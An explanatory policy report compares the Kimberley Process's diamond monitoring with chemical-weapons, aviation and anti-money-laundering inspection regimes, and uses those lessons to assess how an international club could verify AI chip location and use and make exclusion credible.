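The Chemical Weapons Convention has the toughest rule on access. Its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory. The accuser has to explain its suspicion. The organisation's director-general then checks the request, gives the accused government at least 12 hours' notice and sends a team.

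The accused government can't refuse the inspection. Only the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, can stop it, and the council has 12 hours to do so. Three-quarters of all its members would have to agree that the request was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A Kimberley Process mission, by contrast, needs the host government's agreement.

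The host may still protect sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it may offer the team less than full access. But the inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they got, and their report goes to every member. If Venezuela had kept a team like this away from its mines, the inspectors would at least have had to report it.

As of July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no government had used this power, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but didn't request an inspection. An accuser risks a diplomatic quarrel, may have to reveal intelligence, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

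The organisation might also struggle to carry out a challenge inspection on time. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members hadn't designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. Instead of challenge inspections, governments have asked for case-specific missions, including several to Syria and Ukraine. The organisation can't start these itself. Its director-general told members in March 2026 that, despite serious allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" there (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)).

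Routine inspections avoid much of this difficulty because they involve no accusation. In 2025 the organisation's inspectors carried out 200 at chemical plants in 39 countries, and they planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The Kimberley Process finished six review reports in 2026, though the numbers aren't directly comparable, because a chemical inspection covers one plant and a diamond review covers a country's whole system. But the director-general warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent the chemical inspectors from completing their 2026 plan.

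Syria shows that even professional inspectors can miss weapons. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared its weapons, but by March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had found in those declarations. In May 2026, with a new government cooperating, a team found undeclared chemical munitions. Some were rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The inspectors had known for years that Syria's account was incomplete but hadn't been able to find what was missing.

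Advance notice can also defeat an inspection. In January 2026 inspectors visited a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders. They had asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but officials said they had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The removal may have been a mistake, since the new government had been helpful in other ways. But a visit that takes months to arrange gives people time to move evidence, and a parcel of diamonds is much easier to move than 75 cylinders.

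### Making visits regular

ICAO started with a system much like the Kimberley Process's. Member states were supposed to notify ICAO when they didn't follow a safety standard, but many sent nothing, so it couldn't tell who was complying. In 1995 it began offering safety assessments to governments that requested them, which Smillie described as limited in scope and mostly confidential.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted stricter oversight of aviation security. In March 2002 all 187 ICAO members endorsed a plan for regular, mandatory audits by the organization's experts, to begin in 2003. The expected cost was $17.1 million over three years, or about $30,000 a year per member. Other members would see the results, and developing countries would get technical help to correct faults.

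Even these "mandatory" audits needed the host's permission, but every government was due for one, so a refusal would stand out. A Kimberley Process member that never invites reviewers hasn't openly refused them, and this ambiguity helped Venezuela.

### Making a bad report costly

Of the three, the Financial Action Task Force is the most like the Kimberley Process, because in both, governments evaluate one another. Each member answered a yearly questionnaire about how it applied the Task Force's 40 recommendations on money laundering. Teams of three or four legal, financial and law enforcement experts from other member governments also visited each member in turn.

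The Task Force differed more in how it treated governments that performed badly. A failing member first had to report its progress at plenary meetings, and the final penalty was suspension. The Task Force also published a list of countries and territories whose weak controls hindered international cooperation. In February 2002 the list had 19 names, including Russia, Israel and Ukraine. The Task Force later replaced it with what are usually called its black and grey lists.

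Being named on a public list can hurt a country even if no one expels it. Banks that see the list have a reason to check the country's transactions more carefully, delay them or refuse them. The harm therefore starts while the government is still negotiating over its weak controls. Smillie credited "naming and shaming" with helping to bring several countries into compliance, though he didn't try to separate its effect from other pressure.

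The public UN report and the industry's warning to dealers probably put similar pressure on Ghana in 2006, as did the threat of losing its membership. Publicity had less effect on Zimbabwe, and buyers in India and the United Arab Emirates still bought its Marange stones. Publicly naming a country works only if its customers care or their own governments make them care.

The comparison suggests that independence matters less than the campaigners of 2002 tended to assume. The Task Force used peers as reviewers, and so did the team that reported honestly on Zimbabwe in 2009. The UN experts who exposed the problems in Ghana were independent, but they also had more time and a wider mandate. Permanent, independent staff probably matter most for follow-up. The chemical inspectors kept Syria's 26 problems on the agenda for 12 years, whereas Kimberley Process reviewers return to their usual jobs after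 a visit.

Regular visits would have mattered most for Venezuela, and publicity for Ghana. Consequences mattered in all five cases, and they are the hardest part of the Kimberley Process to judge. Its penalty, loss of the legal diamond trade, is much harsher than losing the right to vote in The Hague, but any member can block it.

### Smillie's design for Kimberley

In 2002 Smillie proposed a monitoring system with two kinds of visit. It closely followed the Task Force's system, including the yearly questionnaire and the teams of three or four experts.

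- **Routine missions** would go to every member at least once every two years. The chair would choose the experts from a roster that the members had approved. They would work through nearly 30 questions, such as whether miners had licences and whether there was an audit trail from mine to market.
- **Challenge missions** would investigate a specific suspicion. Any member could request one at any time, and it would take place within two months. No one from the accusing or the accused country could join the team. The accused government could refuse, but the scheme's website would record the request and the answer.

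After either kind of visit, the team would have three weeks to deliver its report, which would go on the website within another three weeks. This was still peer review, since governments would nominate the experts. The system that members adopted in 2003 resembled the proposal in many ways, but it left out the two-year cycle, the right of a single member to trigger a mission, and the publication of reports.

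The two-year cycle would have made little difference in most of these cases. Reviewers visited Zimbabwe in mid-2007 and mid-2009 anyway, and the worst killings happened between those visits. They reached the Republic of Congo and Ghana within about three years of the scheme's start, and a few months' difference wouldn't have mattered much. The exception is Venezuela, which would have been due for a mission by 2005, when its communication with the scheme was just beginning to lapse, but didn't receive its first real visit until October 2008.

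Smillie's questions might have helped more than his timetable, because they covered dealer registers and production statistics, two of Ghana's weak points. But a host can answer yes to every question, so the team would also have had to check the answers, for instance by visiting the market in Akwatia.

If a government had requested a challenge mission to Zimbabwe at the end of November 2008, after the army's operation, a team would have been due by the end of January 2009, five months before the actual mission. Venezuela could have refused a mission, but the refusal would have been on record within weeks, and members would have found it harder to spend two years writing letters. All this assumes that some government would have made the request, and the history of the chemical weapons treaty suggests that many would have preferred not to. Letting campaign groups or a secretariat request missions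 would have made the power more likely to be used, but Smillie reserved it for members.

The publication deadline would have made the 2009 report on Zimbabwe public by mid-August, eleven weeks before the Plenary that had to decide what to do. Journalists obtained the main findings anyway, but governments would have had to respond to an official document instead of a leak. Publishing the mistaken 2007 report would have spread its reassuring conclusion more widely, but it would also have let people who knew Marange point out its errors more than a year before the killings.

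The design in Smillie's 2002 paper would have helped little in the Central African Republic, where reviewers couldn't safely visit much of the country. It also wouldn't have changed the final decision on Zimbabwe, because it left the Plenary to decide how to respond when a government refused a mission or did badly in one, and it proposed no voting rule.

Cost was not a good reason to reject it. In 2010 Smillie estimated that a review by three paid experts would cost $75,000, and added half as much again for a secretariat. At that rate, visiting each of today's 60 Participants every two years would cost about $3.4 million a year, or 4 cents for every $100 of rough diamonds mined in 2025. Prices have risen since 2010, but even double that amount would be small. Smillie calculated that an even larger budget would be less than 0.007% of diamond sales, but he mistakenly translated this into $7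 on a $1,000 ring instead of 7 cents.

### Putting exclusion to a vote

The negotiators considered a way around a veto. Under one option in their August 2001 draft, the Plenary would try for consensus and, if that failed, decide by a simple majority of the voting Participants present. An annex would list matters that needed a larger majority, but the draft left both the list and the size of the majority blank. In 2010 Smillie proposed a list and a threshold. Admitting, suspending or removing a member would take a 75% majority, as would other measures against a member that broke the rules.

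At the 2026 Plenary, which 51 Participants attended, a suspension would have needed 39 votes, so 13 governments could have blocked it. Numbers would have been similar in 2009, so Zimbabwe would have needed about a dozen votes against suspension, including its own. Its neighbours supported it strongly, and other African producers and some trading countries might have joined them. Participants never voted, so it's impossible to say whether Zimbabwe would have avoided suspension. The European Union is a single Participant, so the bloc most likely to favour suspension would presumably have had one vote rather than 27.

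The rule would have made little difference elsewhere. No member objected to the Central African Republic's suspension, and Ghana agreed to its action plan. A vote would have given the Republic of Congo's removal a firmer legal basis. Members could have expelled Venezuela instead of negotiating its departure, though the smuggling would have continued.

Voting could also have helped Zimbabwe. In 2011 the United States and the European Union could reject the chair's approval of Marange exports because it lacked consensus. Under a voting rule they would have had only two votes, and a large enough majority could have overruled them. Campaigners who wanted to end the veto would have lost this protection against such approvals.

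Members of the chemical weapons treaty can act without consensus, and they have done so in a hard case. The treaty's Executive Council usually seeks consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority (OPCW, *Executive Council*). The policy institute FDD (2021) argued that this had kept the organisation working when Russia tried to obstruct it, whereas a single member can paralyse many other bodies. In April 2021 the full conference of members suspended Syria's rights over its use of chemical weapons, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions (DW, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*). Russia and Iran voted against, and either could have blocked the decision under the Kimberley Process's rules.

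The abstentions matter for Smillie's proposal of a 75% majority "of those voting Participants present", because the wording doesn't make clear whether abstentions count. The motion won 85% of the votes for or against, but only 64% of the 136 countries taking part, so it would have passed a 75% rule only if abstentions didn't count. Diamond-trading governments that don't want to accuse a neighbour would probably abstain often, so how abstentions are counted could decide a case.

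Syria's suspension was also slow and mild. Investigators attributed attacks from 2015 to 2018 to its forces, but it wasn't suspended until 2021. It lost the right to vote, stand for election and hold office, the first time the organisation had done this to a member (Quinn and Masterson (2021), *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria got its voting rights back in July 2026, after a change of government. Members were able to suspend Syria because they could decide by vote, but the penalty was too weak to change much and hadn't persuaded the old government to reveal its hidden munitions.

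### Would the producers have stayed out?

Defenders of the 2002 compromise can reply that a loose scheme with the big producers was better than a strict one without them. If Russia and a few African producers had stayed out and kept selling to willing buyers, the certificate would have covered much less of the trade, and smugglers would have had a large legal market outside it. Even Smillie accepted that consensus mattered at the start, because all the major producing and trading countries had to be comfortable with the result.

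Some evidence suggests that the danger was real. There was general resistance to inspectors, and Russia said it would not accept a scheme that exposed its secret production figures. But governments negotiating a text have good reason to exaggerate what would make them reject it. Russia was sharing its figures by 2004, and most members soon accepted visits.

The scheme's first membership check also suggests that producers valued their membership. In 2003 a committee examined every member's laws and dropped nine countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Norway. Those three reapplied and got back in. But the scheme asked them only for adequate paperwork, so their return is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted inspectors.

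Other regimes provide better evidence of how much scrutiny governments will accept. Russia accepted challenge inspections when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors recently visited a former weapons plant there, which is surely more sensitive than a diamond mine. It also joined the Financial Action Task Force in 2003, the year after appearing on its public list. Governments had more to gain from these regimes, since a chemical weapons treaty disarms their rivals and a bad financial reputation affects the whole economy. A diamond producer would have been protecting mainly one export.

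The producers' bargaining position also changed once the scheme began. In 2002 they could sell without certificates, so they had little to lose by staying out. A few years later, they would have lost most of their lawful customers by leaving, but by then the consensus rule let any of them veto stricter terms.

Regular visits and published reports probably wouldn't have driven many producers away, given what they accepted elsewhere and how soon they agreed to reviews. A voting rule was the change most likely to keep a producer out in 2002, because a government could have lost its diamond trade against its will. It was also the only one of Smillie's proposals that could have overcome the objections to suspending Zimbabwe.

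## What a certified-compute club could check

The idea of a certified-compute club goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Trager, Harack and colleagues. The paper proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, with much of its design borrowed from the aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies described above. Certified countries would refuse to import any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries.

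To earn a certificate, a country might have to write these trade bans into its own law. A country that lost its certificate would then be cut off by default unless governments acted together to prevent it. But Trager and colleagues saw a risk that if one or two large markets left, others would drop the bans too. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, suggests starting the club with just a few major states.

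National regulators would license AI models trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would monitor companies itself only where a government asked it to. Trager and colleagues propose keeping international inspectors out of the leading companies because inspectors might learn technical secrets and spread them.

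A government with a leading AI company would therefore vouch for that company, much as Sierra Leone vouches for its diamonds. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared his agency's inspections to a lift company's, and said a sign that the building's owner had checked the lift might be less convincing. But the proposed organisation would also assess whether each country enforced its rules, which the Kimberley Process did not do when it admitted the Republic of Congo.

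Later studies describe the checks in more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify rules on large-scale computing. It also suggests that states could use export controls to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries, which comes close to a club. Harack and Trager returned to the subject with a larger group in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). In August 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argued that verification tools could let the two rivals slow AI development without having to trust each other.

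### Location, use and regulation

A compute certificate could make three different claims: that a country's chips are where their owners say, that people use them only for permitted work, or that the government regulates its AI developers properly. A country could pass on one of these and fail on another. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. The chip's location would not show whether it was running cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

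Anyone can check a published law by reading it, but an outsider can't tell whether an unpublished rule exists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security, partly because governments often don't publish their rules in those fields. Trager and colleagues also limited their plan to civilian AI, so a certified country could have a large military data centre that no certificate covered.

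For civilian AI, they wanted assessors to look at results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it rates countries on 11 outcomes. An assessor would check, for instance, whether the regulator had ever refused a licence and whether it could detect a company training a model without one.

### Chips compared with diamonds

AI chips should be easier to follow than diamonds. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so a club could start counting at the factory instead of along thousands of kilometres of riverbed. Each chip can carry a unique serial number, which stays with it when a dealer mixes it with others. A large cluster also needs a big building and a lot of electricity. Harack and colleagues note that states can already learn the broad outlines of one another's investments in computing and power without cooperation.

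Other differences make a club's job harder. A diamond buyer needs the stone, but a company can rent access to a chip on another continent. Owners can also resell chips. Some chips would start outside any register because someone bought them before the register existed or because a factory outside the club made them.

The club would also have to keep checking chips after they reach an approved buyer, because they can go on working for years. A Kimberley certificate, by contrast, has served its main purpose once the parcel arrives.

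Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that developers would learn to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, inspectors can't concentrate only on the largest buildings.

The available evidence varies a good deal in what it can prove:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Who bought the chips and where they were supposed to go | Chip makers, dealers and customs offices | In use |
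| Chip register | Who should have each chip, and where | The register's operator, relying on owners to report changes | Proposed |
| Location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Chip makers and whoever runs the servers | Feasible, but with real limits |
| Site inspection | That particular chips are physically present | The inspectors, if the host lets them in | Feasible, but costly at scale |
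| Records of computing work | What the chips have been doing | Data-centre operators, chip makers and outside verifiers | Mostly research, with some pilots |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know, including hidden sites | The staff themselves | Ready to use, with uncertain results |

### Sales records and missing chips

The club could start with chip makers' sales records, which show how many chips were shipped and don't depend on what the buyer's government reports. This would let the club run a mirror comparison with a second source that the Kimberley Process usually lacks.

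Smuggling in violation of American export controls gives some idea of how many chips can go untracked despite such records. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the research group Epoch AI estimates from trade data that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a single case from March 2026 in which prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to forward $2.5 billion of AI chips to China.

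These two figures may count some of the same chips, and the second is an allegation, so their sum would be unreliable. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips indisputable but its exact volume unknown. Still, the amounts are large. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if the figure includes servers. A data centre with 100,000 chips would be a hundred times the size at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence.

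Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. A club would have one advantage over the present controls, because governments in transit countries would be members and could lose their certificates. But Guinea and Lebanon were members of the Kimberley Process when suspicious diamonds passed through them, and both remained members.

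The sales records would be more useful if someone kept them up to date. Trager and colleagues suggested exploring a register of who owns AI hardware, with a unique number for each chip. If owners alone reported resales, the register would depend on their honesty, as Guyana's diamond records depended on its miners' weekly sheets. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. That body would still need a way to find out where each chip actually was.

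### Checking a chip's location

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A "landmark" server at a known site sends the signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, each leg of the trip took at most five milliseconds, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

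This gives only a maximum distance. Signals in optical cable travel about a third slower than light in empty space, and networks add further delays, so the chip is probably much closer. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its identity. The servers also have to be fairly close to the chips, because a circle with a radius of 1,500 kilometres can cover several countries. Satellite navigation can't replace this method because, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are too easy to fake.

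Cost seems unlikely to prevent this. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early IAPS study, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET more cautiously expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It favours location signals backed by physical inspections, but thinks the signals' shortcomings have received too little attention. It expects the signals mainly to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive.

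The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the method would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the tracking rules then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the rules, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. His account is still believable because Nvidia has said that its chips can already collect the necessary data, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

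The rules are in the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (*Chip Security Act*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over alleged diversion to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks). Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and Congress expected to release the final text in December.

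The act wouldn't necessarily lead to location signals, because the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and requires only one. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists on-site audits, location signals, and periodic certification by an American company that all its chips are accounted for. The company would first have to show that it kept secure control of the chips. Even then, company certification would be the weakest option for a club, because the owner of the chips would be vouching for them.

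A club would also have to agree on who runs the landmark servers. CSET recommends a trusted third party approved by the Commerce Department, which makes sense for American export controls. Other members might not want a contractor approved by the US government to keep track of their data centres.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors don't need to see every chip to find out whether many are missing. Suppose a member has registered 100,000 chips and 1% of them, or 1,000, are gone. If inspectors pick 300 at random from the register and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is

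1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

The chance of finding a gap depends heavily on the share of chips that are missing, but hardly at all on the size of the register, as long as the register is much larger than the sample. If only 0.1% were missing, the same check would find a gap about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need a sample of roughly 3,000 to get back to 95%.

If all 300 chips are present, the inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 are missing. But Trager and colleagues would start licensing data centres at about 1,000 chips. A country missing 300 chips would still have about a 40% chance of passing this inspection. And a single missing chip could just as well be a broken one that someone threw away without reporting it to the register, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

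The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose at random. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres and all the missing ones come from the same site. Inspectors who count every chip at three sites will check 3,000 chips, ten times as many as before, but they have only a 3% chance of picking the right site. Checking 300 chips chosen at random would still reveal the gap 95% of the time, but those chips would be spread over about 95 of the 100 sites, far too many for a short visit. One solution would be to check the location of every chip by signal and send inspectors where the replies look wrong.

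Audits also work better when owners can't predict them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection has time to borrow chips or prepare excuses.

Sampling from the register cannot detect chips that were never on it. If the country in this example had another 100,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse, all 300 sampled chips could still be where they should be.

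### People who know about hidden sites

Whistleblowers are well placed to report unregistered chips, because somebody has to build, power and staff a hidden data centre. They could also expose false records at a registered site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, since they need no new technology. How well the programmes would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

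The United States may soon test the idea on chip exports. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* describes a bill that would pay and protect people who report export violations to the Commerce Department. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but the House still had to approve it. A reward from Washington might persuade an employee of a trading company in a friendly country to report a violation, but it would be less likely to persuade an engineer at a secret government data centre, who could face prison for talking.

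Baker and colleagues add staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without anyone's permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal their sources and methods to other members. A club would then have to decide how far to trust one member's secret evidence against another.

### Checking what the chips do

Finding the chips does not show what they are being used for. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must check that the work a data centre declares took place and followed the rules, and must also look for undeclared work on known chips and for hidden chips. Their methods are meant for uses that involve thousands of chips for several months, so they would not cover smaller projects.

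One method would use a chip's security features to keep a signed record of what the chip ran. A verifier could examine this record without seeing the company's code or data. Developers have released a limited version, and the UK AI Security Institute has used similar technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that people can hack the current versions, and a country that distrusts the chip's maker has little reason to trust the chip's records.

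Other methods use separate devices. A network tap could copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier could check whether the data fits the declared work. Power meters could show roughly how much computing a site had done. A company that declared half as much work as its electricity use implied would have to explain the difference. These devices could work with chips already in use, though engineers still have several problems to solve.

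Baker and colleagues conclude that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, so it would be a mistake to perfect one of these checks and neglect the rest. If a club had a 90% chance of catching a false computing record but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify whether data centres follow rules on what they compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. A club founded in 2026 could therefore make fairly well-supported claims about where registered chips are, but it would still have to rely heavily on members' and companies' own reports of how the chips are used.

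### A threshold that covers less each year

Even perfect records would be of limited use if the rule they supported was out of date. Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use such a threshold as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. Its advantage is that a verifier can measure it.

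Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed to train a model with a given dangerous ability halves every year. A model that needed 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would need only an eighth as many in 2026, so a developer could legally train it without a licence.

Recent estimates suggest that the price of AI is falling quickly, but they differ on how quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In one example from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost per question fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, which is much faster than Roodman's average.

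In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a much slower fall, with quality-adjusted prices roughly halving each year. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models do more work on each task. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which is closer to a club's concern, since someone trying to misuse AI would presumably look for the cheapest model that was good enough.

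Neither study measures the computing needed to train a model, so a club shouldn't divide its threshold by 13 every year. But a fixed threshold will cover less over time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models, and no club could register every home computer.

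Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold as methods improved. Lowering it would bring in more companies and smaller data centres, which would require more inspections. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They would instead have verifiers watch the most advanced models, to give governments time to prepare defences before similar models become widely available.

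### A review on the company's terms

To find out whether a government regulates its developers well, someone will probably have to look inside the companies. The AI evaluator METR did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It had much more time than a Kimberley Process review team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

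Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company with competitors, but readers have to take METR's word for much of what it found.

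The terms were still better in one respect than those of most Kimberley Process reviews. METR published its main conclusions, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

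Confidentiality would be harder for a club, because the governments reading a review might have companies that compete with the company under review. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets a few staff see secret intelligence under strict rules. They expect the leading AI states would sometimes refuse even that. In those cases, reviewers should at least have a right like METR's to tell the other members that the host withheld evidence.

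## How much monitoring would make exclusion credible

A club's threat to exclude a member is credible if members can justify the exclusion with evidence and a government considering cheating expects them to go through with it. The Kimberley Process met only the first condition with Zimbabwe in 2009. The evidence was strong, but Zimbabwe could count on its friends to block a suspension.

Simple arithmetic helps with both tests. Its probabilities and costs are all illustrative, because nobody has measured how often members of such a club would cheat or how often inspectors would catch them. The results show how the parts of a monitoring system depend on one another, but they don't predict how a real club would perform.

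### Could members justify it?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given member is breaking the rules. The club runs a statistical check, such as comparing chip makers' sales with the member's own register. The check flags 50% of violators but also flags 10% of compliant members by mistake. Among 1,000 such members, it would flag 50 of the 100 violators and 90 of the 900 others. The chance that a flagged member is a violator is therefore

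P(violation given an alarm) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 36%.

That is much higher than 10%, but a flagged member is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

The club then sends inspectors, who confirm 90% of the true violations and wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms. That leaves 45 violators and about two innocent members:

P(violation given an alarm and a confirmation) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0018) ≈ 96%.

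How sure the members need to be depends on the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the probability of a violation, *B* the benefit of excluding a real violator and *C* the harm of excluding an innocent member, exclusion does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If wrongful exclusion does four times as much harm as rightful exclusion does good, exclusion is justified only when the probability of a violation is at least 80%. That probability is 36% after the alarm alone, which justifies an inspection but not exclusion, and 96% after a confirmed finding, which is enough to exclude the member.

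The four-to-one ratio is a guess, but wrongful exclusion could easily do serious harm. A country cut off from chips by mistake might turn to a supplier outside the club and stop reporting. The result also depends on how common cheating is. If only 2% of members cheated, a confirmed finding would mean an 82% chance of a violation, just above the threshold. If 1% cheated, the chance would be 69%, and members would need more evidence.

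The calculation also assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent of the alarm's. A compliant government's poor records could set off a false alarm, and inspectors who spend their visit reading the same records may mistake the same gaps for cheating. If they wrongly confirmed 30% of false alarms instead of 2%, a confirmed finding would have only a 63% chance of being a real violation. To meet the 80% bar, they could wrongly confirm no more than 12.5% of false alarms.

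A guilty host that runs the visit can cause the opposite error. A thorough inspection that found nothing would lower the probability of a violation from 36% to about 5%. But if the host chose the sites, so that inspectors could confirm only 20% of true violations, a clean report would lower it only to 31%. Some governments gave far too much weight to the reassuring 2007 report on Zimbabwe, and Venezuela controlled nearly everything its visitors saw in 2008. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the mathematics of inspection, treats the inspected party's ability to manipulate the inspector's data as a basic part of the problem.

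### Would a cheat expect it?

The arms control debate of the late 1950s concentrated on how to detect violations. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. As a formula, a government has reason not to cheat when

detection × decision × loss > gain.

Detection is the chance that the club confirms a violation, decision is the chance that members then act, and loss is how much the cheat loses by being excluded. With the numbers above, detection is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The table gives the loss that the club would have to threaten, including when inspectors never miss anything.

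| Detection | Share of findings that members act on | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | More than 11 |
| 100% | 20% | More than 5 |
| 45% | 90% | More than 2.5 |

A club that misses more than half of all violations but nearly always acts on those it finds needs to threaten only half the loss that a club would need to threaten if it found every violation but rarely acted. A club with Kimberley's decision rule would therefore gain more from improving that rule than from hiring better inspectors.

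The formula assumes that a cheating member keeps its gain after exclusion. If the member lost the gain too, the required loss would fall by the size of that gain, to about 10 and 1.5 times the gain in the two cases with 45% detection. The formula's assumption is more realistic for AI, because a government that has trained a forbidden model still has it after chip deliveries stop.

Inspecting before excluding also makes deterrence slightly stronger. If the club excluded members on the alarm alone, it would catch 50% of violators instead of 45%, but it would also exclude 10% of compliant members. A government deciding whether to cheat considers how much cheating would raise its risk of exclusion. Cheating would raise that risk by 40 percentage points if the club acted on the alarm alone, and by nearly 45 points if it inspected first, because compliant members would then face a risk of 0.2%.

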